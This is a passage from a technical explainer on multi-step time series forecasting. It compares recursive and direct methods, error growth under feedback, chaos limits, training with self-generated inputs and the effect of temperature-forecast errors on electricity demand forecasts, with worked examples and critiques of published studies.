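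If the fitted coefficient is above 1, the error grows exponentially. With a true coefficient of 0.99 and a fitted one of 1.01, the best forecast has almost returned to the average after 365 steps, while the model predicts a deviation 38 times the starting one. The estimation error is still 0.02, but the fitted model is now unstable even though the system is stable.

### The claim of exponential divergence

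In *The Granularity Paradox*, Moreira (2026) uses the same kind of autoregression to argue against forecasting in short time steps. A year is 12 monthly steps or 365 daily ones, and Moreira claims that even a minor error in a daily model's coefficient leads to "exponential divergence over the horizon". This is true only if the fitted coefficient is above 1. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.92, the two forecasts differ after 365 steps by less than a trillionth of the starting deviation.

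The effect of the number of steps also depends on the length of each step. A deviation that shrinks to 90% of its size every hour shrinks to 81% every two hours. After a day it is down to about 8% of its starting size, whether the model takes 24 one-hour steps or 12 two-hour steps.

Moreira tested ten models on 13 years of Portuguese public contracts for IT services, grouping the data into time steps of six different lengths. For six of the models, the table shows the error in the predicted total over the planning period as a percentage of the actual total.

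| Model | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX (linear autoregression with a covariate) | 20.7 | 32.5 | 32.6 |
| SARIMAX (the same with a seasonal pattern) | 19.2 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 21.0 | 25.8 | 17.2 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 19.7 | 34.6 | 4.4 |
| Holt-Winters (smoothed level, trend and season) | 19.0 | 65.5 | 425.9 |
| Rolling mean | 22.4 | 31.3 | 31.1 |

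The daily forecasts take seven times as many steps as the weekly ones, yet ARIMAX was about as accurate on both, and XGBoost and the LSTM were more accurate on the daily ones. Only Holt-Winters did much worse. If feedback made errors grow exponentially, the other models' daily forecasts would also have been far worse. In its usual form, Holt-Winters extends its latest estimate of the trend in a straight line, so an error in the slope grows in proportion to the number of steps. This is a more likely cause of its poor daily forecasts than exponential feedback.

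All six models did worse with weekly than with monthly data, which seems to support Moreira's argument. However, the paper includes one of them, the rolling mean, as a control without feedback. Something other than feedback must have made its weekly forecasts worse, and the same cause may have affected the other models. The test also used only one series and a single random seed for the neural networks.

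### Noise raises the error of a perfect model too

The last column of the table of demand forecasts shows the error that would remain if the utility knew the coefficient exactly. New noise enters demand every hour, and the forecast can't anticipate it. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of this unavoidable error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-0.9^{2h}}{1-0.9^2}$$

The standard deviation of the unavoidable error more than doubles over the first ten hours and then levels off at the normal spread of demand. A direct forecast has this error too. At ten hours, the wrong coefficient adds about 73 MW² to a noise variance of about 1,850 MW², an increase of 4%.

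An error that rises with lead time is therefore not evidence that feedback makes the forecasts worse. In this example, almost all of the rise comes from noise. In real data, the error from noise and the error from feedback can't be observed separately, so one way to estimate how much error feedback adds is to compare the recursive forecasts with good direct forecasts from the same inputs.

### In a chaotic system, small errors always grow

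Chaos can limit forecasts even when there is no noise. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially under the true rule, so $L$ exceeds 1 even for a perfect model. The *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$ measures the average rate. A small difference $\delta_0$ grows to about $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$, so it reaches a tolerance $\Delta$ after about

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

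*Certified World Models* (2026) tested this formula on neural networks that had learned the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection and a standard example of chaos. The system's exponent is 0.906, and three networks trained with different random seeds had exponents of 0.895, 0.919 and 0.977. How long their forecasts stayed usable grew with the logarithm of the starting accuracy, as the formula predicts. At an exponent of 0.906, making the starting state ten times more accurate extends the usable forecast by only 2.5 time units.

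According to *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), training can't remove this growth from a model that faithfully reproduces a chaotic system, because such a model has an $L$ of at least $e^{\lambda\Delta t}$ for a time step of $\Delta t$. A model that damps its predictions towards the average can have a smaller $L$, but it no longer follows the system's individual swings.

The error stops growing exponentially once it is as large as the system's normal range. At that point, a model that faithfully reproduces the system's behavior has about twice the mean squared error of always predicting the average, as does a single weather simulation at long lead times.

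It is unclear how far this applies to energy data. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a study that estimated the Lyapunov exponent of Tunisia's peak demand to find how far ahead any model could forecast it. The survey concludes that the reliable horizon shortens as air conditioning makes up more of the demand. But the estimates can be doubtful. For one rooftop solar system, the reported exponent was 0.0000934, so a small error would take almost 25,000 time units to grow tenfold. According to the survey, that figure is doubtful because the system's output mostly follows the regular cycle of sunlight, which isn't chaotic.

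### Feeding an average into a curved model

Even with the exact rule and no chaos, a recursive forecast can be wrong on average. A one-step forecast usually estimates the mean, and using it as the next input causes a bias if the rule is curved, though not if it is a straight line. A calibrated temperature forecast caused the same kind of bias when the demand response was curved.

Suppose a series follows $y_{t+1} = 0.05\,y_t^2 + \text{noise}$, where the noise is $+4$ or $-4$ with equal probability, and the current value is 10. The forecast for the next step is 5, which is correct on average. Feeding 5 back in gives a second-step forecast of $0.05 \times 25 = 1.25$. The next value will be 1 or 9, however, and these give 0.05 or 4.05 before noise is added, so the correct average for the second step is 2.05. At the third step, the recursive forecast is 0.08 and the correct average is 1.21.

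Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, derive the general size of the two-step bias for a rule $f$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\text{correct average} - \text{recursive forecast} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 f''$$

In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 16 and the second derivative $f''$ is 0.1, which gives the bias of 0.8. This bias remains even when the model has learned $f$ perfectly, so more data does not remove it. Estimation errors increase the bias because they add to the variation that the recursion ignores.

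In *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, Politis and Wu (2023) restore the missing variation by adding random noise to each prediction before feeding it back. They simulate many rollouts this way and average the results. In the example, half of the simulated paths go through 1 and half through 9, and the average at the second step is 2.05. In practice the distribution of the noise is unknown, so they draw the values from the model's past errors. The simulated paths also provide a prediction interval. A direct model instead avoids the bias by learning the two-step average from the data.

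### Splitting the error into three parts

According to a common rule of thumb, recursive forecasts have more bias and less variance than direct ones. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, argue that either part of this can be wrong. They split the expected squared error at a given lead time into

$$\text{noise} + \text{structural gap} + \text{estimation variance}$$

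The noise is error that no forecaster can avoid. The structural gap is the extra error that remains even with the best forecaster a given type of model can express. The estimation variance comes from fitting the model to a limited sample, so it shrinks as the sample grows.

**The structural gap of linear models.** Take a linear model with two lags:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = b_1y_t + b_2y_{t-1}$$

Applying it twice gives

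$$\hat{y}_{t+2} = b_1\hat{y}_{t+1} + b_2y_t = (b_1^2+b_2)\,y_t + b_1b_2\,y_{t-1}$$

A direct two-step model has two free coefficients, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The recursive model can match any such pair because setting $b_2 = c_1 - b_1^2$ leaves the cubic equation $b_1^3 - c_1b_1 + c_2 = 0$, which always has a real solution. Green and colleagues conclude that for linear models the structural gap is the same with both methods, whatever the data.

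That conclusion is too general. A recursive model with one lag and a one-step coefficient of $b$ has a two-step coefficient of $b^2$, which can't be negative. If a series follows $y_{t+2} = -0.5\,y_t + \text{noise}$, a direct model with one lag can learn the coefficient $-0.5$, but a recursive one can't.

Even when a suitable recursive model exists, one-step training may not find it. If the coefficient in that series is $+0.5$ instead, $b = 0.71$ would give the right two-step forecast. But successive values of this series are uncorrelated, so training on one-step errors gives $b = 0$, and the recursive forecast is always the average. This is consistent with *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, which reports that direct forecasts are more robust when the model doesn't match the process behind the data.

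**The structural gap of nonlinear models.** Green and colleagues then add a product term, $b_3y_ty_{t-1}$, to the one-step model. Applying this model twice gives

$$\hat{y}_{t+2} = (b_1^2+b_2)\,y_t + b_1b_2\,y_{t-1} + b_3(b_1+b_2)\,y_ty_{t-1} + b_1b_3\,y_t^2 + b_3^2\,y_t^2y_{t-1}$$

(The paper mistakenly gives the first two coefficients as $b_1+b_2^2$ and $2b_1b_2$, but the argument doesn't depend on them.) A direct model of the same form has only the first three terms, so the recursive model can represent some curves that the direct one can't. But the recursive model's five coefficients depend on only three numbers, so they can't vary independently, and the last one can never be negative. Which model has the smaller gap depends on the data.

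**Estimation variance.** Small errors in the one-step coefficients change the $h$-step coefficients. The Jacobian matrix $J_h$ lists how much each $h$-step coefficient changes per unit of change in each one-step coefficient. Green and colleagues use it to write the estimation variance of a recursive forecast as that of the one-step forecast times a factor:

$$T_h = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\left(J_h\,\Sigma\,J_h^{\top}\,\tilde{Q}\right)}{\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma\,Q\right)}$$

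Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the fitted one-step coefficients. The matrices $Q$ and $\tilde{Q}$ contain the average products of the terms in the one-step and $h$-step models, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula is an approximation for small estimation errors.

With one lag, the $h$-step coefficient is $b^h$, its derivative is $hb^{h-1}$, and the factor is $(hb^{h-1})^2$. For $b = 0.9$, the factor is 1 at one step, 15 at ten steps and 0.08 at fifty. It rises and then falls, as in the example with the fitted coefficient of 0.92.

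A direct model can be less precise than recursion even when recursion's factor is above 1. At two steps with $b = 0.9$, the factor for recursion is 3.24. Green and colleagues' formula for direct models, which treats the forecast errors as independent, gives 1.81. But successive two-step errors share an hour of noise, and including this overlap raises the direct model's factor to $1 + 3b^2 = 3.43$, slightly above that of recursion. *Forecasting* likewise reports that recursion uses the data more efficiently if the model is correctly specified. For nonlinear models, though, Ben Taieb and Atiya expect recursion to have the higher variance in general, especially if the fitted function is steep or strongly curved.

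### A test on transformer data

Green and colleagues tested both methods on ETTm1, a version of the electricity transformer data with a reading every 15 minutes. The neural networks received the last 50 readings and forecast the next two. Each network had one hidden layer with only two units, so that network size, rather than the amount of data, would limit accuracy. The team trained each version with 50 random seeds at a range of sample sizes.

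With enough training data, the recursive network had the lower average error in both training and testing, but its test error varied more from seed to seed at every sample size. So recursion had less bias and more variance here, which is the reverse of the rule of thumb.

We can learn little from this test about ordinary recursive forecasters, however. Green and colleagues trained the recursive network on its two-step error, with its first prediction fed back, so it could adapt to using its own predictions in a way that a forecaster trained only on one-step errors can't. The tiny hidden layer also favours recursion, because applying the same network twice lets it represent more complicated functions. That advantage could disappear with a larger network. The test also covers only two steps, so a prediction is fed back only once.

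### Measurement noise favours direct forecasts

In simulations of linear series with two lags, Green and colleagues distinguished between process noise, which changes the quantity itself, and measurement noise, which changes only the reading. Recursive forecasts tended to do better than direct ones when process noise dominated, and worse when measurement noise dominated. Measurement noise also biased the fitted coefficients.

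Attenuation explains why measurement noise hurts recursive forecasts more than direct ones. Suppose true demand follows the autoregression with $b = 0.9$, but the meter's noisy readings have a reliability ratio of $\lambda = 0.8$ (the $\lambda$ from the section on covariates, not the Lyapunov exponent). A one-step model with one lag learns the coefficient $\lambda b = 0.72$, which is right for one step. Recursion over $h$ steps uses $(\lambda b)^h$, which applies the correction for noise $h$ times, whereas a direct model learns $\lambda b^h$, which applies it once.

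If the latest reading is 100 MW above average, the direct forecast for two hours ahead is 64.8 MW above average and the recursive forecast is 51.8 MW above. For ten hours ahead, the figures are 27.9 MW and 3.7 MW. The recursive forecast returns to the average much too quickly, even though its one-step forecasts are as accurate as possible from one noisy reading. A model with more lags would lose less accuracy, because it can average out some of the noise before making its first prediction.

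## Direct forecasts, and training on self-generated inputs

There are two ways to limit the errors that feedback adds. One is to avoid feedback by predicting every step from observed data. The other is to keep the feedback but train the model on its own predictions, so that its inputs in training resemble its inputs in use.

### One model per step, or one model for all steps

The utility can forecast the next 24 hours with 24 separate models or one model with 24 outputs. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) compared both designs with recursion and with two hybrids. In the table, $H$ is the horizon and $s$ is the block length.

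| Strategy | Number of models | Output of each model | Uses predictions as inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | the next value | yes |
| Direct, separate models | $H$ | the value at one lead time | no |
| Direct, multiple outputs | 1 | all $H$ values | no |
| Direct, in blocks | $H/s$ | $s$ consecutive values | no |
| Direct-recursive | $H$ | one value, from the history and all earlier predictions | yes |

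A recursive model is the fastest to train. A model with multiple outputs takes somewhat longer, and separate models for each lead time take about $H$ times as long. Separate models can also produce a jagged forecast. If demand should rise smoothly through the morning, the 7 am model may forecast slightly too high and the 8 am model slightly too low, and nothing in their training removes the resulting dip. A model with multiple outputs tends to produce more consistent forecasts from hour to hour, but it has to use the same inputs and settings for every lead time, even if the next hour and the next day need different ones.

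The direct-recursive hybrid trains each model on the true values of the earlier steps, then runs it on predicted ones. It therefore still requires training separate models, and errors in earlier predictions still affect later ones.

### Forecasting withdrawals from cash machines

Ben Taieb and colleagues tested the strategies on data from the NN5 forecasting competition, two years of daily withdrawals from 111 British cash machines. The task was to forecast the next 56 days. Every strategy used the same simple method, which finds the past periods most similar to the current one (the "neighbours") and averages what happened next. The table shows the percentage errors for two of the 12 configurations they tried, identical except that one removed seasonal patterns first. The error measure divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

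| Strategy | Seasonal patterns left in | Seasonal patterns removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 23.71 | 21.39 |
| Direct, separate models | 23.06 | 21.65 |
| Direct, multiple outputs | 21.55 | 20.27 |
| Direct, in blocks | 21.70 | 20.15 |
| Direct-recursive | 40.37 | 21.58 |

Forecasting with multiple outputs beat both recursion and separate models in all 12 configurations. Recursion beat separate models in nine of them, even though it fed its predictions back as inputs 55 times. Removing the weekly and monthly patterns before forecasting helped recursion about as much as switching to multiple outputs did.

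Ben Taieb and colleagues attribute the success of multiple-output models to preserving the dependence between days, but the averaging method suggests a simpler reason. Given the same neighbours, averaging their 56-day continuations as a whole gives practically the same forecast as averaging them one day at a time, so the two direct designs differ mainly in how they choose the number of neighbours. The separate models choose it for each of the 56 days, whereas the multiple-output model chooses one number for all days and has far more data for that choice. The comparison probably measures the accuracy lost by tuning 56 models on a short record.

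### Transformers, with and without feedback

In *The Power of Architecture*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on transformers, the type of neural network behind most foundation models. One version predicted the whole horizon at once, while a recursive version predicted a patch of values, usually 16, and used it as input for the next patch. They trained the recursive version by *teacher forcing*, using only true past values as training inputs.

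On seven datasets, the recursive version's MSE was 36% to 237% higher, depending on the dataset and network design. On the hourly transformer data, ETTh1, MSE rose from 0.552 to 1.233 for one design and from 0.510 to 1.319 for another. Shen and colleagues attribute the increase to accumulating errors and exposure bias.

Feedback doesn't always add this much error, though. In *To See Far, Look Close*, Ma, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to predict a block of values, then fed each predicted block back as input until the forecast covered the horizon. Given 720 hours of history, PatchTST forecast the next 720 hours of ETTh1 with an MSE of 0.455 when it predicted 96 hours at a time, and 0.521 when it predicted all 720 at once. Blocks of 96 require seven rounds of feedback for this horizon, compared with 44 for patches of 16.

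Ma and colleagues report improvements of up to 13.9% over direct forecasting. But for each horizon they chose the best of four block lengths after seeing the test errors, and one of the four was the direct forecast, so the improvement could never be negative. Fixing the block length at 96 in advance is a fairer check. At the longest horizon, this gives lower errors than the direct forecast for all eight models on ETTh1, but higher errors for most of them on the Weather dataset.

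The number of steps in a daily cycle may explain the difference. On ETTh1, 96 steps cover four days. The Weather data have a reading every ten minutes, so 96 steps cover 16 hours, and the model never predicts a full day during training. A short history also hurts block recursion. When the models received only 96 steps of history, the input contained no observed values from the second block onward, and direct forecasts sometimes did better.

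Conflicts during training may explain why a model trained on a long horizon does worse than a short-horizon model run repeatedly. Ma and colleagues found that the near and distant parts of the horizon often pull the network's parameters in different directions, and that the distant part has more influence. This is partly because the most distant of the four parts they compared contains 384 of the 720 steps. Giving the early steps more weight in training might therefore recover some of the short-horizon model's advantage without feeding forecasts back in as inputs.

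### How foundation models cover a long horizon

Newer Chronos foundation models feed their forecasts back as input less often. The original Chronos forecast one step at a time, according to *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025). Its successor, Chronos-Bolt, predicts 64 steps, appends them to its input and repeats, according to *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026). A 512-step forecast therefore needs seven rounds of feedback instead of 511.

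*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts up to 1,024 steps in a single pass. Its input covers both the past and the future. Unknown future values are entered as zeros, with a mask that distinguishes them from real zeros, and known future covariates go in the same positions of their own series. Ansari and colleagues justify this design by its speed, but it also means that the model doesn't use its own predictions as inputs.

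Other developers still feed forecasts back into the model as inputs. Moirai 2.0 does this several patches at a time, according to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025). Such models output several quantiles for each step, so their developers must also choose which values to feed back. If only the median is appended, the model predicts the next patch from a single path and doesn't account for how uncertain that path is.

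### Complete and incomplete inputs

The experiments so far disagree about whether recursion or direct forecasting is better. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, proved which is better for linear systems. They compared three ways to forecast $H$ steps ahead from the latest observation:

- a one-step model, trained on its one-step errors and then run recursively;
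- the same kind of model, trained on the errors of its whole rollout (a *multi-step loss*);
- a direct model with separate coefficients for each step.

The direct model has many more coefficients than a one-step model. If the utility forecasts demand from current demand and one future covariate, a linear one-step model has two coefficients. A linear direct model for 24 hours has 600, because each hour's forecast can depend on current demand and all 24 covariate values.

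If the latest observation contains everything relevant about the present, all three models approach the ideal forecast as the amount of data grows, and their extra error relative to that ideal shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data. Somalwar and colleagues proved that this extra error is smallest for the one-step model, larger for the model trained with a multi-step loss, and largest for the direct model. The one-step model benefits because the same rule applies at every step and each of its training errors contains the noise of only one step.

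The direct two-step forecast has only slightly more estimation variance than the recursive one in the previous section's first-order autoregression, with a coefficient of 0.9. With a coefficient of 0.5, it has 1.75 times as much as the recursive forecast. The gap closes as the coefficient approaches 1, which Somalwar and colleagues also found for a single series.

**If the latest observation is noisy or leaves something out,** the order reverses. Each model then has some error even with unlimited data, which is smallest for the direct model and largest for the one-step model. The proof is that the direct model can use any coefficients, whereas a multi-step loss finds the best coefficients that one repeated rule can produce. One-step training also produces a repeated rule, but doesn't optimize it for later steps.

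The noisy demand meter from the previous section is such a case. The table adds a multi-step loss to that comparison. It shows the forecasts, in MW above average, after the meter reads 100 MW above average. The direct forecast is the best possible from a single reading.

| Lead time (hours) | One-step training | Multi-step loss over ten hours | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 86 | 72 |
| 5 | 19 | 48 | 47 |
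| 10 | 4 | 23 | 28 |

Training with the multi-step loss gives a coefficient of about 0.86. Over the ten hours, this removes about 93% of the extra squared error that one-step training causes. The forecast for the first hour gets worse, however, because one coefficient can't be right for every lead time.

Incomplete inputs can also make a recursive forecast return to the average too slowly. Somalwar and colleagues give an example with two hidden quantities, where the forecaster sees only a noisy reading of one. Deviations in the true system eventually shrink by 10% per step, but the one-step model's fitted coefficient is 0.99, so its forecast deviations shrink by only 1% per step.

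These results are limited in scope because all three models use only the latest observation. A forecaster with a long history can often infer what a single reading leaves out, so direct forecasting has less of an advantage when the input window is more complete. The proofs also cover only linear models. Somalwar and colleagues found the same two orderings in a simulated nonlinear system, but Green and colleagues showed that nonlinear recursion can have lower bias and higher variance than direct forecasting, so the ordering could differ in other systems.

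The choice matters more when a controller acts on the forecasts. Somalwar and colleagues simulated a controller that plans 20 steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. In one system with incomplete observations, only the controller with the direct model kept it stable. With complete observations, the one-step model again needed less data than the model trained on a multi-step loss. The direct model also led to better control than the model trained on a multi-step loss, although its predictions were worse.

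### Three ways to train with feedback

A multi-step loss trains the model on exactly the task it will perform:

1. Choose a moment in the training data and give the model the true history up to that point.
2. Run the model recursively for $H$ steps.
3. Add up the squared errors of all $H$ predictions.
4. Calculate how this sum changes with each of the model's parameters, through the whole chain of predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

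The calculation in the last step can become unstable. In a model with one coefficient $g$, the prediction for step $h$ is $g^hy_T$, and its derivative with respect to $g$ is $hg^{h-1}y_T$. At 48 steps, the derivative's factor in front of $y_T$ is about 4,200 for $g = 1.1$, 0.34 for $g = 0.9$ and practically zero for $g = 0.5$. In an unstable model, the last few steps therefore dominate training, and a small adjustment can overshoot badly. In a strongly damped model, the later steps have almost no influence. Shorter training rollouts reduce both problems, but they leave the rest of the horizon untrained.

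*Scheduled sampling*, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, mixes true and predicted inputs:

1. Start with teacher forcing, so that all inputs are true values.
2. At each later point in training, keep the true value as the next input with probability $p$, and otherwise use the model's own prediction.
3. Train the model to predict the recorded next value from this mixed input.
4. Lower $p$ gradually, so that the model sees more and more of its own predictions.

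*Dataset aggregation* achieves something similar by adding to the training data. The best-known version for time series is Data as Demonstrator, from 2015, which Somalwar and colleagues describe as teaching a predictor to correct its own errors at each step:

1. Fit a one-step model to the recorded data.
2. Run it recursively from many points in the training data.
3. Pair each predicted input with the value that was recorded next, and add these pairs to the dataset.
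4. Refit the model to the enlarged dataset and repeat.
5. Keep the version with the lowest rollout error on validation data.

This method needs no derivatives through the chain of predictions, so it also works with decision trees. However, it requires refitting the model several times, and the dataset accumulates inputs that earlier versions of the model produced but the final version may never receive.

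Scheduled sampling and dataset aggregation both pair a predicted input with the target that followed the true input. Suppose a cold front arrives an hour earlier than the model predicted, and demand jumps. The training pair then has low demand as its input and high demand as its target, although the recorded demand was already high at the input hour. With enough such pairs, the model learns to jump back to the recorded path instead of continuing from its input.

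In a linear system with complete inputs, this does no harm on average, because the best two-step forecast is the rule applied to the one-step forecast and the surprises cancel out, which they don't when the rule is curved. In the previous section's example, $y_{t+1} = 0.05\,y_t^2 + \text{noise}$, a current value of 10 leads to a prediction of 5. The value recorded one step after a predicted 5 averages 2.05, while the value recorded one step after an observed 5 averages 1.25. A model trained on both kinds of pair is therefore given different average targets for the same input.

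### The same numbers can need different continuations

Exposure bias is usually described as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (June 2026) argue in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* that a recursive forecaster may also lack the information needed to determine what its inputs mean.

Their first theorem concerns inputs that never occur in the recorded data. One-step training measures a model's error only on recorded inputs. If the best one-step model produces an input outside that set, its next prediction has no effect on the training error. The proof changes such a model's output only in a small region around the new input. The changed model has the same one-step error as the original but gives different two-step forecasts.

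Green and colleagues split the difference between two models' second forecasts into two parts. One is the difference between the models' forecasts from the input that the rollout generated. The other is the difference between their first forecasts, multiplied by the model's sensitivity to its latest input. The error-growth bound in the previous section also depends on that sensitivity, but a model with low sensitivity can still make a wrong forecast from an input it has never seen.

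Strictly, the theorem applies to few real series. If random noise can push a series to any value, no input is impossible, and enough data would eventually determine the model's output everywhere. But rare inputs cause much the same problem in practice, because a few examples only weakly constrain the model's output for them. Most networks are smooth, which helps somewhat because it ties the output for a rare input to the outputs for similar ones.

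A toy example shows a different failure, in which the generated input does occur in the data but means something else there. The series repeats every three steps:

$$y_{t+1} = y_{t-2}$$

The forecaster receives only the latest two values, which don't include the one that determines the next step. Green and colleagues consider three histories, written here with the newest value first.

| Last three values | What the forecaster sees | Next value | Value after that |
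|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1 | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, −1 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |

After (1, 1), the next value is 1 or −1. If both are equally likely, the best one-step forecast is their average, 0. After (0, 1), the best forecast is −1.

A recursive forecast from (1, 1) first predicts 0. With that 0 as the newest input, the model receives (0, 1) and predicts −1. But the correct second value is 1 for both histories that begin with (1, 1), so the forecast from (0, 1) should be −1 when the 0 was observed and 1 when the model generated it. The model has made no estimation error, since it gives the best possible one-step forecast given only the input values.

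Scheduled sampling would add the pair (0, 1) → 1 to a dataset that already contains (0, 1) → −1. With equal numbers of each, the model would learn to predict 0, which is wrong in both cases. Green and colleagues suggest giving the model the *provenance* of its inputs, here by marking each value as observed or predicted. The marks separate the two cases and make both forecasts exact. In this example, a window of three values would also solve the problem.

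Their second theorem gives the largest possible benefit. Let $Z$ be the generated input, $P$ its provenance and $Y$ the value to predict. Knowing $P$ lowers the smallest achievable mean squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z, P] \mid Z\right)\right]$$

This is the variance of the best forecasts across inputs that have the same numbers but different provenance, averaged over all inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero if provenance makes no difference to the forecast. In the toy example, if the input (0, 1) is observed as often as it is generated, the best forecasts for the two cases are −1 and 1, so the marks reduce the error for that input from 1 to 0.

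### What happened on real and simulated data

Green and colleagues tested these ideas on the first series from each of the ETTh1 and Weather datasets, and on Mackey-Glass, a simulated chaotic series. A small neural network received 20 values and forecast the next 20 recursively. They trained it with teacher forcing, scheduled sampling, or scheduled sampling plus provenance marks, using five random seeds for each. Scheduled sampling lowered the share of true inputs from 100% to 20% over training.

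They first checked whether generated inputs differ from observed ones. A simple linear classifier could tell them apart, and its accuracy generally rose with the number of steps fed back. The difference was clearest on ETTh1 and weak on Weather.

The next table shows the MSE of each version's rollouts divided by that of the teacher-forced network. Values below 1 are improvements.

| Data | Part of the horizon | Scheduled sampling | With provenance marks |
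|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | early | 1.04 | 0.86 |
| ETTh1 | middle | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| ETTh1 | late | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Mackey-Glass | early | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Mackey-Glass | middle | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Mackey-Glass | late | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Weather | early | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Weather | middle | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Weather | late | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Scheduled sampling raised the error on ETTh1 by 4% to 7%, but cut the error late in the horizon on Mackey-Glass by about 11%. With provenance marks, the error on ETTh1 fell instead, but the early forecasts on Weather became much worse. The effect of the marks also varied a lot between runs. The late gain on ETTh1 was 4%, with a reported spread of 13 percentage points, so it could easily be zero. The early gain of 14%, with a spread of 8 points, is more convincing.

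Green and colleagues also kept fixed the inputs that the teacher-forced network had generated at each step and trained new networks on them. The new networks often matched or beat the original on Mackey-Glass and Weather but did much worse on ETTh1. Green and colleagues take this as evidence that generated inputs pose a different prediction problem. But the new networks were the same type as the original, so they could in principle have learned the same function and done no worse. They more likely did worse on ETTh1 because of too little data, incomplete training or a change between the training and test periods.

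In this experiment, provenance marks made almost no difference, perhaps because they are the same for every rollout at a given step. After five steps of feedback, for example, every rollout has five predicted values and 15 observed ones, in the same positions. A network trained only on inputs from that step would receive identical marks every time and could learn nothing from them. The marks can help only if the training data mix inputs with different marks, as scheduled sampling does.

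The network with provenance marks also tended to generate inputs that were easier to continue. Late in the rollout, the other two networks often predicted the next value more accurately from the inputs it generated than from their own. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the later inputs that its early predictions produce. These results don't establish that conflicting targets, as in the toy example, caused the errors on real data. The tests also didn't include a direct forecaster, which might have beaten all three networks.

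### When each choice makes sense

The utility has a fixed 24-hour horizon, several years of data and imperfect meters, so it should probably start with one model that outputs forecasts for all 24 hours at once. Separate models for different lead times are worth the extra effort mainly when those lead times need different inputs and there is enough data to tune each model.

One-step recursion works better when data are scarce, readings are accurate and the input window contains most of what determines the next value. It also suits problems where the horizon varies between forecasts. For horizons of hundreds of steps, feeding back large blocks of predictions is a good compromise if each block covers at least a full daily cycle and the history is much longer than a block.

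For some tasks, such as estimating how long a demand peak might last, the utility needs whole simulated paths in which each hour is consistent with the ones before it, rather than a single forecast for each hour. A recursive model with random noise added at each step provides these paths. If the model's inputs are incomplete, a multi-step loss is the most direct way to improve it, as long as the training rollouts are short enough to keep the gradients stable. Dataset aggregation is the alternative for decision trees and other models without usable gradients. Scheduled sampling helped on one series and hurt on another, so it is harder to recommend without a trial.

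Whichever method the utility uses, it should select the model by its rollout error on validation data, because two models with the same one-step error can produce very different rollouts.

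## When covariate errors enter the feedback loop

Suppose a utility forecasts hourly demand recursively from an imperfect temperature forecast. Each hour, the model takes in a new temperature error along with its previous demand prediction, which still contains the effects of earlier temperature errors.

### A recursion with wrong temperatures

Suppose demand, as a difference from its average, follows

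$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,x_{t+1} + \text{noise}$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the temperature during the hour being forecast. The utility knows $a$ and $b$ exactly, and its latest demand reading is correct. Only the temperature forecast is wrong, by $u_h$ at lead time $h$. The resulting error in the demand forecast, $e_h$, starts at zero and follows

$$e_h = a\,e_{h-1} + b\,u_h = b\left(u_h + a\,u_{h-1} + a^2u_{h-2} + \dots + a^{h-1}u_1\right)$$

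Let $a$ be 0.9 and $b$ be 1 MW per degree. If the temperature forecast is 1 °C too warm in every hour, all the terms have the same sign. After 24 hours they add up to

$$\frac{1-0.9^{24}}{1-0.9} = 9.2 \text{ MW}$$

If the temperature errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, they partly cancel. Their variances add up instead, which gives a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.9^{48}}{1-0.9^2}} = 2.3 \text{ MW}$$

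Most weather errors lie between these extremes. The table shows the typical size of the demand error in MW at four lead times. Persistence is again the correlation between errors in successive hours.

| Error in the temperature forecast | 1 hour | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C, independent | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 °C, persistence 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 °C, persistence 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
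| 1 °C, always too warm | 1.0 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Growing steadily to 1 °C at 24 hours, independent | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Growing steadily to 1 °C at 24 hours, always too warm | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.5 |

A small bias can therefore matter more than larger random errors. Suppose the temperature forecast has independent errors of 1 °C and is also half a degree too warm throughout. The bias makes up only a fifth of the mean squared temperature error, but it causes about 80% of the squared demand error after 24 hours. The usual accuracy score of a weather forecast doesn't separate bias from random error.

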